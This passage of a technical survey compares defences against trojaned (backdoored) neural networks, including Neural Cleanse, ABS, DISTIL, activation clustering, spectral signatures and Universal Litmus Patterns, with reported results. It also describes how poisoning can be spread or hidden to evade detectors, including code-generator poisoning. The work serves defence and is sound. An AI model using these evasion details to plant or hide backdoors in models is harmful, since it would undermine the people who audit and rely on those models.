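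The experiment used only one clean and one trojaned model per combination, so it shows that Neural Cleanse can fail on deep networks but gives little evidence of how often. It doesn't isolate the effect of depth either. The deepest network had the fewest parameters, and Neural Cleanse failed with the shallowest network on GTSRB, a dataset where it had originally succeeded with an eight-layer network.

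A larger comparison also gives little support to depth as the main cause. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, ran Neural Cleanse on 85 clean and 85 trojaned models. It caught 13 of 24 trojaned AlexNets, 15 of 24 VGG16s and 20 of 37 ResNet-50s. These rates differ little, although AlexNet is by far the shallowest of the three. The dataset made a greater difference, with Neural Cleanse catching only 4 of 15 trojaned models on a subset of ImageNet with watermark triggers. It also wrongly flagged 31 of the 85 clean models. These researchers were promoting a rival detector, but their results agree with Qiu and colleagues' finding that Neural Cleanse is unreliable on standard networks.

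### Clean images and running time

Neural Cleanse assumes that the defender's clean images are correctly labelled, but its objective uses only the candidate label y, not the images' true labels. A defender who wants to leave out images that already belong to y can identify them from the model's predictions. True labels are useful for checking the model's accuracy and are needed for the retraining that removes a trojan.

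The main experiments used the full training sets, which someone who downloads a model often won't have. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with half of each test set, which was 5,000 images for MNIST but only 325 for PubFig. The trojaned models' anomaly indices stayed above 3, and the clean models' stayed below 2.

Neural Cleanse's running time grows with the number of labels. The YouTube Face model took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total. Stopping every search early, then finishing only those for the most suspicious labels and a random sample for comparison, reduced the total to 1.3 hours. For the largest face-recognition models, with 2,622 labels, a full analysis could take up to 17 days.

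### Successors that rely less on trigger size

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) report in *TABOR* that Neural Cleanse almost completely fails when the size, shape and position of the trigger vary, a much harsher assessment than its designers give. They point out that inversion always returns some pattern, even for a clean label, and that in a trojaned model the pattern may be unrelated to the real trigger. TABOR adds penalties to the objective to rule out implausible patterns and replaces the mask's norm with a new measure of trigger quality.

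TABOR's improvement applies to a narrower range of triggers. It covers only geometric shapes and common symbols in a corner of the image, and excludes irregular triggers such as watermarks. It still needs clean images that resemble the training data.

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) starts from neurons instead of labels. It varies the activation of one neuron while holding the others in its layer fixed, and checks whether any label's score rises sharply. It then reconstructs a trigger for each of the most suspicious neurons. The released code flags the model if one of these triggers works on more than 88% of images, so the verdict depends on how well a trigger works, not on whether it is smaller than the others. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) report detection rates above 90% for ABS in most cases with one image per label, and say that Neural Cleanse needs many images and small triggers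 to perform well.

ABS assumes that one neuron, or a few, produce most of the trojan's effect. Qiu and colleagues tested this assumption by varying how much of the training data they poisoned, using VGG16 and ResNet18 on CIFAR10 and GTSRB. When they poisoned 11% of the data, the attack still worked on more than 99% of images, but ABS missed it in all four combinations of model and dataset. They suggest that lighter poisoning spreads the trojan over many neurons. Even 11% is a lot of data for an attacker to poison, and the BadNets-style models in the Neural Cleanse experiments used 10% to 20%.

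In a second test, Qiu and colleagues poisoned half of the data but kept every weight within 0.01 of its value in a clean model. ABS's best recovered trigger for VGG16 on CIFAR10 then worked on 56% of images, compared with 58% for the clean model, so the score barely distinguished the two. Scores were also much lower for ResNet18 than for VGG16, even when both models were clean.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues designed a third alternative, the data-limited detector DL-TND. For each label k, it computes two kinds of change:

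- a universal one, a single mask and pattern that changes the predictions for images of all other classes but leaves images of class k alone;
- a separate one for each image, which pushes that image towards k.

If k is the target of a trojan, both kinds of change should use the same shortcut. DL-TND therefore compares the activations they produce in the network's penultimate layer, and marks k as a target if the cosine similarity is close to 1 for most images. It doesn't use the size of the change to decide. The search still favours small masks, though, and the researchers suggest trying several values of λ for large triggers.

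DL-TND used five images per class for CIFAR10 and the ImageNet subset, and two for GTSRB. It groups the images by the model's predictions, so they need no labels for this step. With a similarity threshold of 0.7, DL-TND correctly classified 84 of the 85 clean models and 82 of the 85 trojaned ones, while Neural Cleanse correctly classified 54 and 48. The results depend on the threshold, and for values between 0.54 and 0.896 the researchers guarantee only that DL-TND catches over 76.5% of trojaned models and passes over 82% of clean ones.

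### Detection with one clean image, or none

Other successors aim to reduce the need for clean images. *DeepInspect*, by Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), trains a generative model to reconstruct triggers. According to the comparison by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, it needs no validation images but still uses trigger size to detect trojans. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, by Sun and Kolter (2023), recovers a trigger from a single clean image. The method first adds random noise to the classifier's input to make the classifier less sensitive to small perturbations. It works poorly on triggers other than patches.

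DF-TND, a data-free detector from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, can start from images of random noise. It searches for a small mask and pattern that make neurons in the penultimate layer respond as strongly as possible, then measures how much each label's score has risen. In a trojaned model, the target label's score should rise far more than the others. The AUC was 0.99 with noise images, but the test involved only ten trojaned and ten clean networks.

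Both of their detectors did worse when the trojan itself was less reliable:

| Share of training data poisoned | Attack success rate | DL-TND, AUC | DF-TND, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30% | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 0.7% | 65% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

*DISTIL*, by Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), tries to avoid adversarial perturbations by restricting its search space. It uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture through many denoising steps. At each step, gradients from the classifier under test push the picture towards a chosen target class and away from a chosen source class. DISTIL also adds fresh noise at every step to break up patterns that work only if every pixel is exactly right.

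DISTIL then adds the resulting pattern to images of the source class. The score for each pair of classes is the average probability that the model gives the target class minus the average probability it gives the source class. The model's overall score is the highest of these, and the calculation does not use the trigger's size.

Mirzaei and colleagues compared DISTIL with earlier methods on models from BackdoorBench and from TrojAI, a series of test sets of clean and trojaned models. K-Arm, included below, is an inversion method that spends most of its search time on the most promising labels. The BackdoorBench row shows the average of the published accuracies over 11 attacks on three datasets.

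| Test set | Neural Cleanse | ABS | K-Arm | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorBench, average | 58.8% | 57.6% | 61.9% | 88.5% |
| TrojAI round 0 | 75.1% | 70.3% | 91.3% | 83.1% |
| TrojAI round 1 | 72.1% | 68.5% | 90.0% | 82.9% |
| TrojAI round 2 | 63.0% | 61.2% | 76.4% | 79.5% |
| TrojAI round 3 | 61.4% | 57.6% | 82.0% | 78.4% |
| TrojAI round 4 | 58.6% | 53.7% | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| TrojAI round 11 | 52.9% | 51.4% | 61.7% | 80.4% |
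| TrojAI object detection | 51.1% | 46.8% | 46.3% | 63.7% |

DISTIL's clearest advantage is on BackdoorBench, where the attacks include blended, warped and image-specific triggers. On TrojAI's classifiers, it averaged 81.4%, but K-Arm did better in three of the six rounds. DISTIL's average was higher because of its result in round 11, which has models with up to 130 classes and triggers that work only under certain conditions. Its 63.7% on object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them, was the best result in the comparison but is too low to rely on. It is unclear which metric the TrojAI figures use, because the main paper calls them accuracies while the supplement to *DISTIL* gives identical numbers as AUCs.

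The method transferred well between architectures on BackdoorBench, scoring between 87.6% and 92.8% on four networks, including a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It also scored between 81.3% and 90.8% on all-to-all attacks, where Neural Cleanse has no anomalous label to find.

Only the inversion step of DISTIL is data-free. To compute the score, the defender needs clean, held-out images of the source classes. Mirzaei and colleagues also chose DISTIL's settings using TrojAI's training models, which are labelled as clean or trojaned. With fixed settings, accuracy fell by 2.5 to 7.1 percentage points, depending on the round.

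Checking every pair of classes also takes time. DISTIL needed an average of 14.4 hours for a model from round 11. A faster version, which tries only the source class whose features differ most from each target's, took 0.2 hours. It was 2.3 to 5.6 points less accurate in Mirzaei and colleagues' results, although they say it doesn't sacrifice accuracy.

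## Activation clustering and spectral signatures: looking for anomalous training samples

Trigger inversion works backwards from a finished model to a possible trigger, but a defender who has the training data can look for the poisoned samples directly. Two methods for this appeared in November 2018. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, introduced activation clustering, and *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, by Tran, Li and Mądry, introduced spectral signatures.

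Activation clustering and spectral signatures both rely on the fact that a trojaned network gives a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker the same label for different reasons. It responds to the features of a speed-limit sign in the first image and to the combination of a stop sign and a sticker in the second. This difference shows up in the activations of the network's later layers, even when the images are too varied to separate by their pixels.

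### Splitting each class in two

In activation clustering, the defender:

1. trains a network on the suspect data;
2. runs every training sample through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer;
3. groups the samples by label;
4. reduces each sample's activations to ten numbers, using independent component analysis;
5. splits each group into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every sample to the nearer of two centres;
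6. judges whether either cluster is poisoned.

K-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so a final step is needed to decide whether the class is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of making that decision.

Exclusionary reclassification removes one cluster, trains a new network on the remaining data, and uses it to classify the removed samples. The new network should give legitimate samples the label they had in the training data, but assign poisoned samples to their true class because it has not learned the trigger. The score is l/p, where l is the number of removed samples that keep their label and p is the number assigned to the most common other class. A score below 1 indicates poison. Across ten classes, the poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and the clean ones at least 3.54.

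The other two tests avoid the retraining but are less reliable. One compares the clusters' sizes, since a small cluster may hold the poison while a clean class tends to split more evenly. However, two clean digit classes split 30/70, almost the same as the 29/71 split of a poisoned class of warning signs. The other uses the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. Clean classes scored 0.07 to 0.11 and poisoned ones 0.09 to 0.33, and the warning signs scored 0.09 with or without poison.

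The clustering itself worked almost perfectly in the original experiments:

| Data | Attack | Share poisoned | Samples sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Each digit to the next one | 10% | 99.97% |
| LISA traffic signs | Stop sign to speed limit | 15% and 33% | 100% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | Positive to negative | 10% | 100% |

Results on digits were nearly identical with 15% and 33% poisoned. At 10% poisoning, clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% of digits correctly, while calling every sample clean would have been right for 90%. The trigger in the film reviews was a made-up signature, "travelerthehorse", at the end of the text.

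Activation clustering can separate poisoned from clean samples even when a class has natural subgroups that could form the clusters instead. Chen and colleagues merged 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6, and clustering still sorted 99.9% of samples correctly. They suggest this worked because the network had to learn to distinguish 7s and 8s from 4s, but not from each other.

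After finding the poisoned samples, the defender can correct their labels and continue training. For a digit model with 33% poisoning, this took 14 epochs (passes through the data used), compared with 80 for training from scratch. The error on a mixture of clean and triggered digits fell from 31–35%, depending on the class, to at most 1.6%.

### Scoring samples along one direction

Spectral signatures also start with a network trained on the suspect data, but score each sample instead of splitting the class. For every class, the defender takes the samples' features from a late layer, subtracts the class average, and finds the direction in which the results vary most. The score is

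τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

Here R(xᵢ) is the feature vector of sample i, R̄ is the average feature vector for its class, and v is the top right singular vector of the matrix of centred features, the direction in which the features vary most. A group of poisoned samples far from the rest adds a lot of variation, so v tends to point towards it.

Suppose a class has ten samples with two features each. Four clean samples are at (0, 1), four are at (0, −1), and two poisoned ones are at (5, 0). The average is (1, 0). After centring, the clean samples are at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the poisoned ones are at (4, 0). The squares of the first feature add up to 40 and those of the second to 8, and the two features are uncorrelated, so v is (1, 0). Each clean sample scores (−1)² = 1, and each poisoned sample scores 4² = 16.

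The defender removes the samples with the highest scores and retrains the network from scratch. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned samples they expect in a class. In the example, they expect at most two, so they would remove both poisoned samples and one clean one.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR10 with a ResNet. They took images from one class, added a single coloured pixel or a small X or L shape, and put 250 or 500 of them into another class, which already had 5,000 images. They call these poisoning rates 5% and 10%. Three of their attacks gave these results:

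| Attack | Poisoned images added | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane to bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% |
| Aeroplane to bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% |
| Car to cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% |
| Car to cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% |
| Horse to deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% |
| Horse to deer | 500 | 99.9% | 0 | 1.6% |

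The method missed the most poisoned samples in the attack where the trojan was least effective, but too few remained to reinstall the trojan. After retraining, the success rate of all three attacks was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

This procedure removes suspect samples without determining whether the dataset was poisoned. The defender doesn't know the target label, so they remove the same number of samples from every class. If they expect at most 500 poisoned samples, they remove 7,500 CIFAR10 images, at least 7,000 of them clean. Accuracy on clean test images stayed between 92% and 93%, but it might fall more with a dataset that has few examples of rare cases. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, which published the paper, objected that Tran and colleagues had not tested whether harmless outliers would mislead the method.

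### Too little poison, or too much

Tran and colleagues prove that their scores can separate the two groups if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, with ε < 1/2

where μ_D and μ_W are the average features of the clean and poisoned samples, σ² is an upper bound on the variance within each group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. At 10% poisoning, the averages must be at least 7.7σ apart. At 1%, the required distance is 24.5σ. The method can still work at shorter distances, since this is a sufficient condition and the constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, but it explains why small amounts of poison are harder to find.

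Poisoning a large share of the class also makes detection harder, because the scores of the clean and poisoned groups move closer together. If the two groups' averages are a distance d apart, then after centring the clean group lies εd from the class average and the poisoned group (1 − ε)d from it. In the example above, these distances were 1 and 4. With half the class poisoned, both would be 2.5, and every sample would score 6.25.

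Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, a single-author preprint from September 2026, measured both methods on CIFAR10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays with two classes. The trigger was a 3 × 3 white square, and it worked on more than 91% of test images in every poisoned setting. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Dataset | Dataset poisoned | Target class poisoned | Poison found by clustering | Spectral AUC | Highest possible AUC |
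|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 99.6% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.8% | 0.940 | 0.941 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 99.5% | 0.894 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR10 | 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR10 | 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR10 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.778 |

The last column shows the highest AUC possible under Tamang's calculation, even with a perfect ordering within the target class. Tamang converts each score to a rank within its class, so the top samples in clean and poisoned classes count as equally suspicious. On the X-rays, the spectral method almost reached the maximum, so the fall from 0.986 to 0.894 is weak evidence about the method itself.

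Both methods did fail on CIFAR10 at 10% poisoning. The poisoned images came from all the other classes and made up half of the target class. The centring calculation predicts the spectral result, which Tamang doesn't explain. Clustering probably failed because Tamang's version flags a cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the class. Exclusionary reclassification has no such limit and might have caught the poison, but Tamang didn't test it.

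Clustering also raised false alarms on clean data. In five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR10 that differed only in random seed, it flagged 3.46% of the images in one run, 3.00% in another and none in the other three.

An attacker can backdoor CLIP, a method for training models on images paired with captions, by poisoning very little of the training data. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) considers attacks that poison only 0.01% of it. Captions also provide no fixed classes for grouping samples. The paper reports that detectors designed for labelled data could fail here, while older outlier tests worked well. One such test compares a sample's distance to its kth nearest neighbour with the same distance for each of its k nearest neighbours. Poisoned images had much sparser surroundings than clean ones, so a low poisoning rate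 doesn't always make detection hard.

Detection also depends on which layer is examined. Tran and colleagues couldn't detect the poison from raw pixels, but succeeded with many of the later layers and got the best average results from the second-to-last residual unit. Chen and colleagues found that on MNIST, the last hidden layer alone worked better than a combination with earlier layers, which respond to simple features such as edges. An attacker who controls the training can also remove the difference these methods look for. Wang and colleagues describe the Wasserstein Backdoor attack, which adjusts the network so that its internal features for triggered images resemble those for clean ones.

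### What the methods need and which trojans they can find

Neither score depends on how many pixels the trigger covers, so in principle trigger size matters little. The original experiments don't fully test this because their image triggers were all small. The strength of the network's response probably matters more. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR10 leaves poisoned and clean samples poorly separated. Tran and colleagues had more success with single-pixel triggers, although they missed 57 images with one and 24 with another.

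Both methods calculate everything from the network being inspected, so they carry over fairly easily to new architectures. Tran and colleagues got similar results with a ResNet and a VGG, and Chen and colleagues used small convolutional networks for both images and text. The defender still has to find a suitable layer in each new architecture.

Both methods require white-box access. This is a small obstacle for a defender who has the dataset, since they can train a network on it themselves.

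Class-specific attacks don't necessarily defeat these methods. The digit experiment used an all-to-all attack, and clustering identified the poison in every class. The stop-sign attack and all of Tran and colleagues' main attacks each drew their poison from one source class. But none of these experiments used cover samples, so they don't test the case where the attacker deliberately confines the trigger to the source classes, which a later method called SCAn addresses.

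The defender needs the training set with its assigned labels, but nobody has to mark which samples are poisoned. Chen and colleagues present their method's ability to work without trusted data as its main advance over earlier defences. But the poison must leave a trace that differs from ordinary samples. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested both methods on data where an attacker had replaced secure code with insecure code that did the same job, without adding a trigger. Neither method reliably isolated the poisoned samples in any of the three models tested.

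These requirements rule out both methods for a model downloaded without its training data. Clean images of the same kind can't replace that data, because the methods look for the poisoned samples themselves. The original data doesn't help either if the attacker wrote the trojan directly into the weights, because the data then contains no poisoned samples. Wang and colleagues describe one such attack, which finds and changes weights in a face-recognition network so that the network admits unauthorised people.

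For defenders who have the model but not the training samples, *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) computes a small image change for each pair of classes and tests statistically whether any change is unusually small, much as Neural Cleanse does for labels.

### Flagging unusual inputs at run time

Defenders can also check inputs for triggers while the model is in use. *MDTD* (Rajabi, Niu and colleagues, 2023) estimates each input's distance from the decision boundary by measuring how much noise it takes to change the model's prediction. Like STRIP, it relies on the trigger keeping the prediction stable. The defender sets a threshold using the distances of a few clean samples, then flags inputs that lie unusually far from the boundary.

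To check the idea, Rajabi and colleagues used 200 clean and 200 triggered images per test to estimate the radius within which random noise leaves the label unchanged. On CIFAR10, the average radius was 0.015 for clean images, 0.875 for images with a BadNets trigger and 0.308 for images with a blended trigger. The results were less consistent on traffic signs, where the clean average was 0.308 and one of the six triggers had a lower average, 0.239. A test for unusually large radii would miss most images with that trigger. An attacker who knows about the method can train the network to shift these radii. In Rajabi and colleagues' tests, this reduced detection but also pushed accuracy on clean images below 50%.

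Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED) instead follows an input through the layers of the network. At each layer, it ranks how close the input's activations are to those of the class the model predicts, and it flags inputs with an unusual sequence of ranks (*TED-LaST*, 2025). According to *TED++* (2025), a clean input stays near its class throughout, while a triggered one starts near another class and moves to the target class in the deeper layers. TED therefore needs white-box access, whereas MDTD can also work from outputs alone.

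Any such detector also depends on what the defender counts as normal. *TMT* (2026), which studies models that control robots from camera images and instructions, points out that an unfamiliar task can shift the model's behaviour without any attack. Conversely, a trojan may make the robot pursue the wrong object using movements that each look normal.

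## Universal Litmus Patterns: probing a model with learned images

Anomaly detectors work without examples of the attack. A defender who makes such examples can instead treat trojan detection as an ordinary classification problem, with networks as the inputs. In *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2019), Kolouri, Saha and colleagues trained hundreds of clean and trojaned networks, then used them to learn a few images on which the two kinds of network give different outputs.

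Universal Litmus Patterns (ULPs) are learned images. The defender runs them through a suspect model and passes the outputs to a small classifier, which returns the probability that the model contains a trojan.

Kolouri and colleagues chose to compare networks by their outputs. Two networks for the same task may have different numbers of layers and neurons, so their weights can't be matched directly, but both return one score for each class.

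### Optimising the patterns and the classifier together

Let f₁, …, f_N be the example networks, and let cₙ be 1 if network n is trojaned and 0 if it is clean. The defender chooses a number of patterns, M, and looks for the patterns z₁, …, z_M and the classifier h that minimise

Σₙ L(h(g(fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M))), cₙ) + λ · Σₘ R(zₘ)

Here fₙ(zₘ) is the list of logits (raw class scores, before conversion to probabilities) that network n gives for pattern m. The pooling function g combines the logits for all M patterns into one vector, and the loss L is high when the classifier's prediction differs from the network's label. Minimizing the first sum therefore favours patterns whose logits help the classifier distinguish clean networks from trojaned ones.

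The second sum keeps the patterns smooth. R is the total variation of a pattern, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 5, 5 has a total variation of 5, while 0, 5, 0, 5 has 15. The weight λ sets how strongly the optimisation favours even patches of colour over noise.

In each training step, the defender runs the patterns through example networks and compares the classifier's answers with the labels. Backpropagation then adjusts the classifier and the patterns' pixels, while the example networks' weights stay fixed. Trigger inversion also optimises an image against a fixed network, but it repeats the optimisation for every suspect model. With ULPs, the defender optimises once, against many networks, and reuses the result.

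Kolouri and colleagues also wanted the patterns to work on networks unlike the examples, so they used dropout. Dropout switches off random neurons, which made each example network behave a little differently from one step to the next. They compare this to rotating or shifting images when training an image classifier.

The Universal Litmus Patterns paper suggests that ULPs work because a trojaned network has learned to treat its trigger as a key feature of the target class, wherever it appears in the image. On this account, optimisation fills each ULP with many trigger-like shapes, and a trojaned network is likely to respond to one of them. The paper offers this as an intuition and does not test it separately.

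### Tied to K classes and one input size

In the main experiments, g joins the logits end to end. A network with K classes returns K logits for each of the M patterns, so the classifier receives a vector of K × M numbers. With ten patterns, the vector has 100 numbers for the ten digits of MNIST, 430 for the 43 classes of GTSRB and 2,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet.

The classifier has weights for each of these numbers, so a classifier trained on 430 numbers cannot accept the 100 that a digit model returns. Kolouri and colleagues also tried taking the maximum or average over the M patterns. This shortens the vector to K numbers, but its length still depends on the number of classes, and the results were no better than with the full vector.

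The models must also list the same classes in the same order, because each of the classifier's weights applies to a particular class. MNIST and CIFAR10 both have ten classes, but a classifier trained on digit models would treat a CIFAR10 model's score for "dog" as a score for the digit 5.

The patterns have the same size and colour format as the example networks' input images. A defender could resize them for a network with larger inputs, but they would no longer be the images the optimisation found. For a new task, the defender has to train new example networks and learn new patterns.

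### Tests with unseen triggers

Kolouri and colleagues describe their collection as about 2,000 networks per dataset, half of them trojaned. The exact numbers were 1,800 for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR10, 2,000 for Tiny ImageNet and two sets of 2,000 for GTSRB. One GTSRB set used networks similar to VGG, a plain stack of convolutional layers, and the other used networks similar to ResNet, which adds shortcuts that skip layers.

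Each trojaned network had one trigger that made it classify images from one source class as one target class, though the trigger may have worked on other classes too. The researchers made 20 triggers by hand, each 5 × 5 pixels, or 7 × 7 for Tiny ImageNet. They used ten to train the detector and the other ten to test it. On GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, the test networks also had pairs of source and target classes not used in training.

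To find out whether the optimisation mattered, they trained the same kind of classifier on networks' responses to images of random noise. They also ran a search for triggers, based on Neural Cleanse. The AUCs were:

| Networks | Noise images, M = 1 / 5 / 10 | Trigger search | ULPs, M = 1 | ULPs, M = 5 | ULPs, M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG-like | 0.94 / 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
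| CIFAR10, VGG-like | 0.62 / 0.68 / 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB, VGG-like | 0.61 / 0.59 / 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-like | 0.56 / 0.55 / 0.58 | Not reported | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-like | 0.61 / 0.50 / 0.54 | Not reported | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

One pattern is too few. On the GTSRB ResNets, a single ULP did no better than noise, while five reached an AUC of 0.96. Using ten instead of five made little difference, and on Tiny ImageNet the AUC fell slightly.

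Overfitting could explain that fall. Ten patterns give the Tiny ImageNet classifier 2,000 numbers per network, and it had only one or two thousand networks to train on. With noise images on MNIST, the AUC dropped from 0.94 to 0.86 as the number of images rose, which fits this explanation.

Surprisingly, the classifier could tell most trojaned MNIST networks from clean ones by their response to a single noise image, which contained no trigger-like shapes. However, the researchers had trained the trojaned networks with a poisoned-to-clean ratio of 50%, and that much poisoned data may change how a network responds to many kinds of unusual input.

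When the poisoning ratio was reduced to 1%, the score for five noise images fell to almost 60%, while that for five ULPs stayed above 95%. This is the best evidence that the optimised patterns detect something more specific than the general effects of heavy poisoning, but it comes only from MNIST, the easiest of the four datasets.

The "unseen" test triggers were not used in training, but they came from the same hand-made set as the training triggers and were the same size, whereas a real attacker could choose a different kind of trigger.

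The networks were fairly weak on two of the datasets. The paper calls their performance near state-of-the-art, but the trojaned networks correctly classified only 79.5% of clean CIFAR10 images and 45.1% of clean Tiny ImageNet images. The eight-layer CIFAR10 network in the original STRIP experiments reached about 87%. It is therefore unclear how well ULPs work on more accurate networks.

In *Odyssey*, Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) reran the method on the Tiny ImageNet networks that Kolouri and colleagues had made and published. They got an accuracy of 96.5%, close to the original 95.8%, so the result is reproducible, at least on those networks.

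### The "Neural-Cleanse" baseline

In the published paper, Kolouri and colleagues call the trigger search in the table "Neural-Cleanse", but it is a variant they devised. In an earlier version of the paper, they called it "Baseline" and reported the same scores.

The variant runs one search for each pair of source and target classes, rather than one per target label. Each search seeks a patch that makes the model classify images of the source class as the target class. Kolouri and colleagues supplied the size of the attacker's trigger, so the search needed no mask penalty. They scored the whole model by the loss of the most successful pair.

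Knowing the trigger size is an advantage that a real defender wouldn't have, and searching pair by pair suits attacks with one source class.

The scoring rule may have cancelled out these advantages. A clean network can have two classes so similar that a small patch changes its prediction from one to the other. If the score depends only on the easiest pair, such a network looks trojaned. This might explain the AUC of 0.59 on CIFAR10, where the networks were not very accurate and probably confused several classes. The anomaly index in the original method, by contrast, compares each label with the others in the same model.

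In the experiment, ULPs did better than one reasonable form of trigger search on three sets of networks, but this doesn't show how they compare with the original version of Neural Cleanse.

### Triggers larger or smaller than those in training

The objective doesn't include trigger size, but the patterns may still come to depend on it because the example networks all carry triggers of some particular size. Kolouri and colleagues tested this on GTSRB with five ULPs. Patterns learned from networks with 7 × 7 triggers detected 5 × 5 triggers with an AUC of 0.83, and the reverse test gave an AUC of 0.80.

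With matching trigger sizes, five ULPs scored 0.88 on the GTSRB VGGs and 0.96 on the ResNets. The paper doesn't specify which architecture it used for the size test, so the loss was somewhere between 0.05 and 0.16. That is a noticeable drop for a modest change, since a 7 × 7 patch has about twice the area of a 5 × 5 one but both are small.

A defender doesn't know the size of the attacker's trigger, so the scores with mismatched sizes are probably more realistic. Including triggers of many sizes among the example networks might fix the mismatch, but it would probably require more networks.

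Edraki and colleagues tried a bigger change, colour filters that alter every pixel. ULPs classified 62.9% of those CIFAR10 models correctly. The filters can't fully explain this low figure, because accuracy was only 68.6% on the same group's main CIFAR10 collection, which mixes four architectures.

### Two meanings of "agnostic"

Kolouri and colleagues write that their approach is "agnostic to the network architecture", because it uses only the relationship between a network's inputs and outputs. This is true in that the test will run on any network with the right input format and list of classes, but, as with STRIP, it may still give the wrong answer.

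To find out how well the patterns transfer, Kolouri and colleagues trained two further groups of GTSRB networks with randomised structures:

- 300 clean and 300 trojaned VGG-like networks, which varied in depth, in the number of convolutional filters and in the number of units in the fully connected layers;
- 200 clean and 200 trojaned ResNet-like networks, which varied in depth and in the number of filters.

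In tests, ten ULPs learned from networks of a single fixed structure continued to work on random networks of the same type. When patterns learned on VGG networks were used on ResNets, or the reverse, the paper reports "some sensitivity loss". It advises learning the patterns on the type of network the defender wants to inspect.

Kolouri and colleagues are more cautious on their own project page, where they describe transfer to similar architectures as good but transfer between VGG and ResNet as limited. The paper presents the results as curves without stating the AUCs, so the only summaries in words are "some" and "limited", which give rather different impressions.

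The evidence supports a narrow reading of "agnostic", in which a defender who knows that a suspect model is some kind of VGG doesn't need to know its exact depth or width. Both descriptions contradict the stronger reading, in which architecture doesn't matter at all, because there would then be no reason to prefer example networks of the same type.

Edraki and colleagues likewise attribute the poor results on their mixed collection to the difficulty of finding patterns that work across architectures. They were promoting their own detector, but their explanation is consistent with the limits that Kolouri and colleagues found. Both groups used convolutional networks, so neither result covers vision transformers.

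### A fast test that needs many labelled models

Checking a model with ULPs takes one forward pass per pattern. On a single P100, a graphics processor released in 2016, Kolouri and colleagues measured these times for one network:

| Dataset | ULPs | Pairwise trigger search |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 10 milliseconds | about 3 minutes |
| CIFAR10 | about 18 milliseconds | about 4 minutes |
| GTSRB | about 20 milliseconds | about 30 minutes |

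The paper's claim that ULPs are 90,000 times faster than Neural Cleanse comes from the last row. Much of the gap comes from searching over pairs of labels. GTSRB has 43 labels but 43 × 42 = 1,806 ordered pairs, so a search with one run per label would need only 1/42 as many runs. Each run would take longer because it would use images from all the other classes, but ULPs are probably well below 90,000 times faster than the original Neural Cleanse. At 20 milliseconds, a ULP test would still be far quicker than any form of trigger inversion.

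These times leave out the training of the example networks. If each network takes ten minutes to train and the defender needs 1,000, training them one after another takes about 167 hours, or a week. In that time, the pairwise search could inspect about 333 GTSRB models. On these assumptions, ULPs save computing time only if the defender has several hundred models to check, all for the same task.

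A company that hosts models for download might be in that position, but a hospital that wants to check one diagnostic model is not. Kolouri and colleagues describe their goal as identifying untrusted suppliers on a large scale. Defenders could reduce the work by sharing their detectors, but sharing is risky because attackers who had full knowledge of the patterns and the classifier evaded detection in Kolouri and colleagues' tests.

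Testing a suspect model requires no labels and no images other than the ULPs. The defender doesn't need to see the model's weights, but the model must return its logits. Probabilities would carry almost the same information, because their logarithms differ from the logits only by a constant for each image, but the defender would then need to train the classifier on probabilities too. The top label alone would not provide enough information.

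Kolouri and colleagues also say that they don't need access to the training data. This is true of the poisoned data used to train the suspect model, and testing that model requires no labelled images. However, someone must first train the example networks on correctly labelled images for the same task. Kolouri and colleagues had public datasets for this, but a defender who downloads a model built on private medical scans would need enough labelled scans to train hundreds of similar models.

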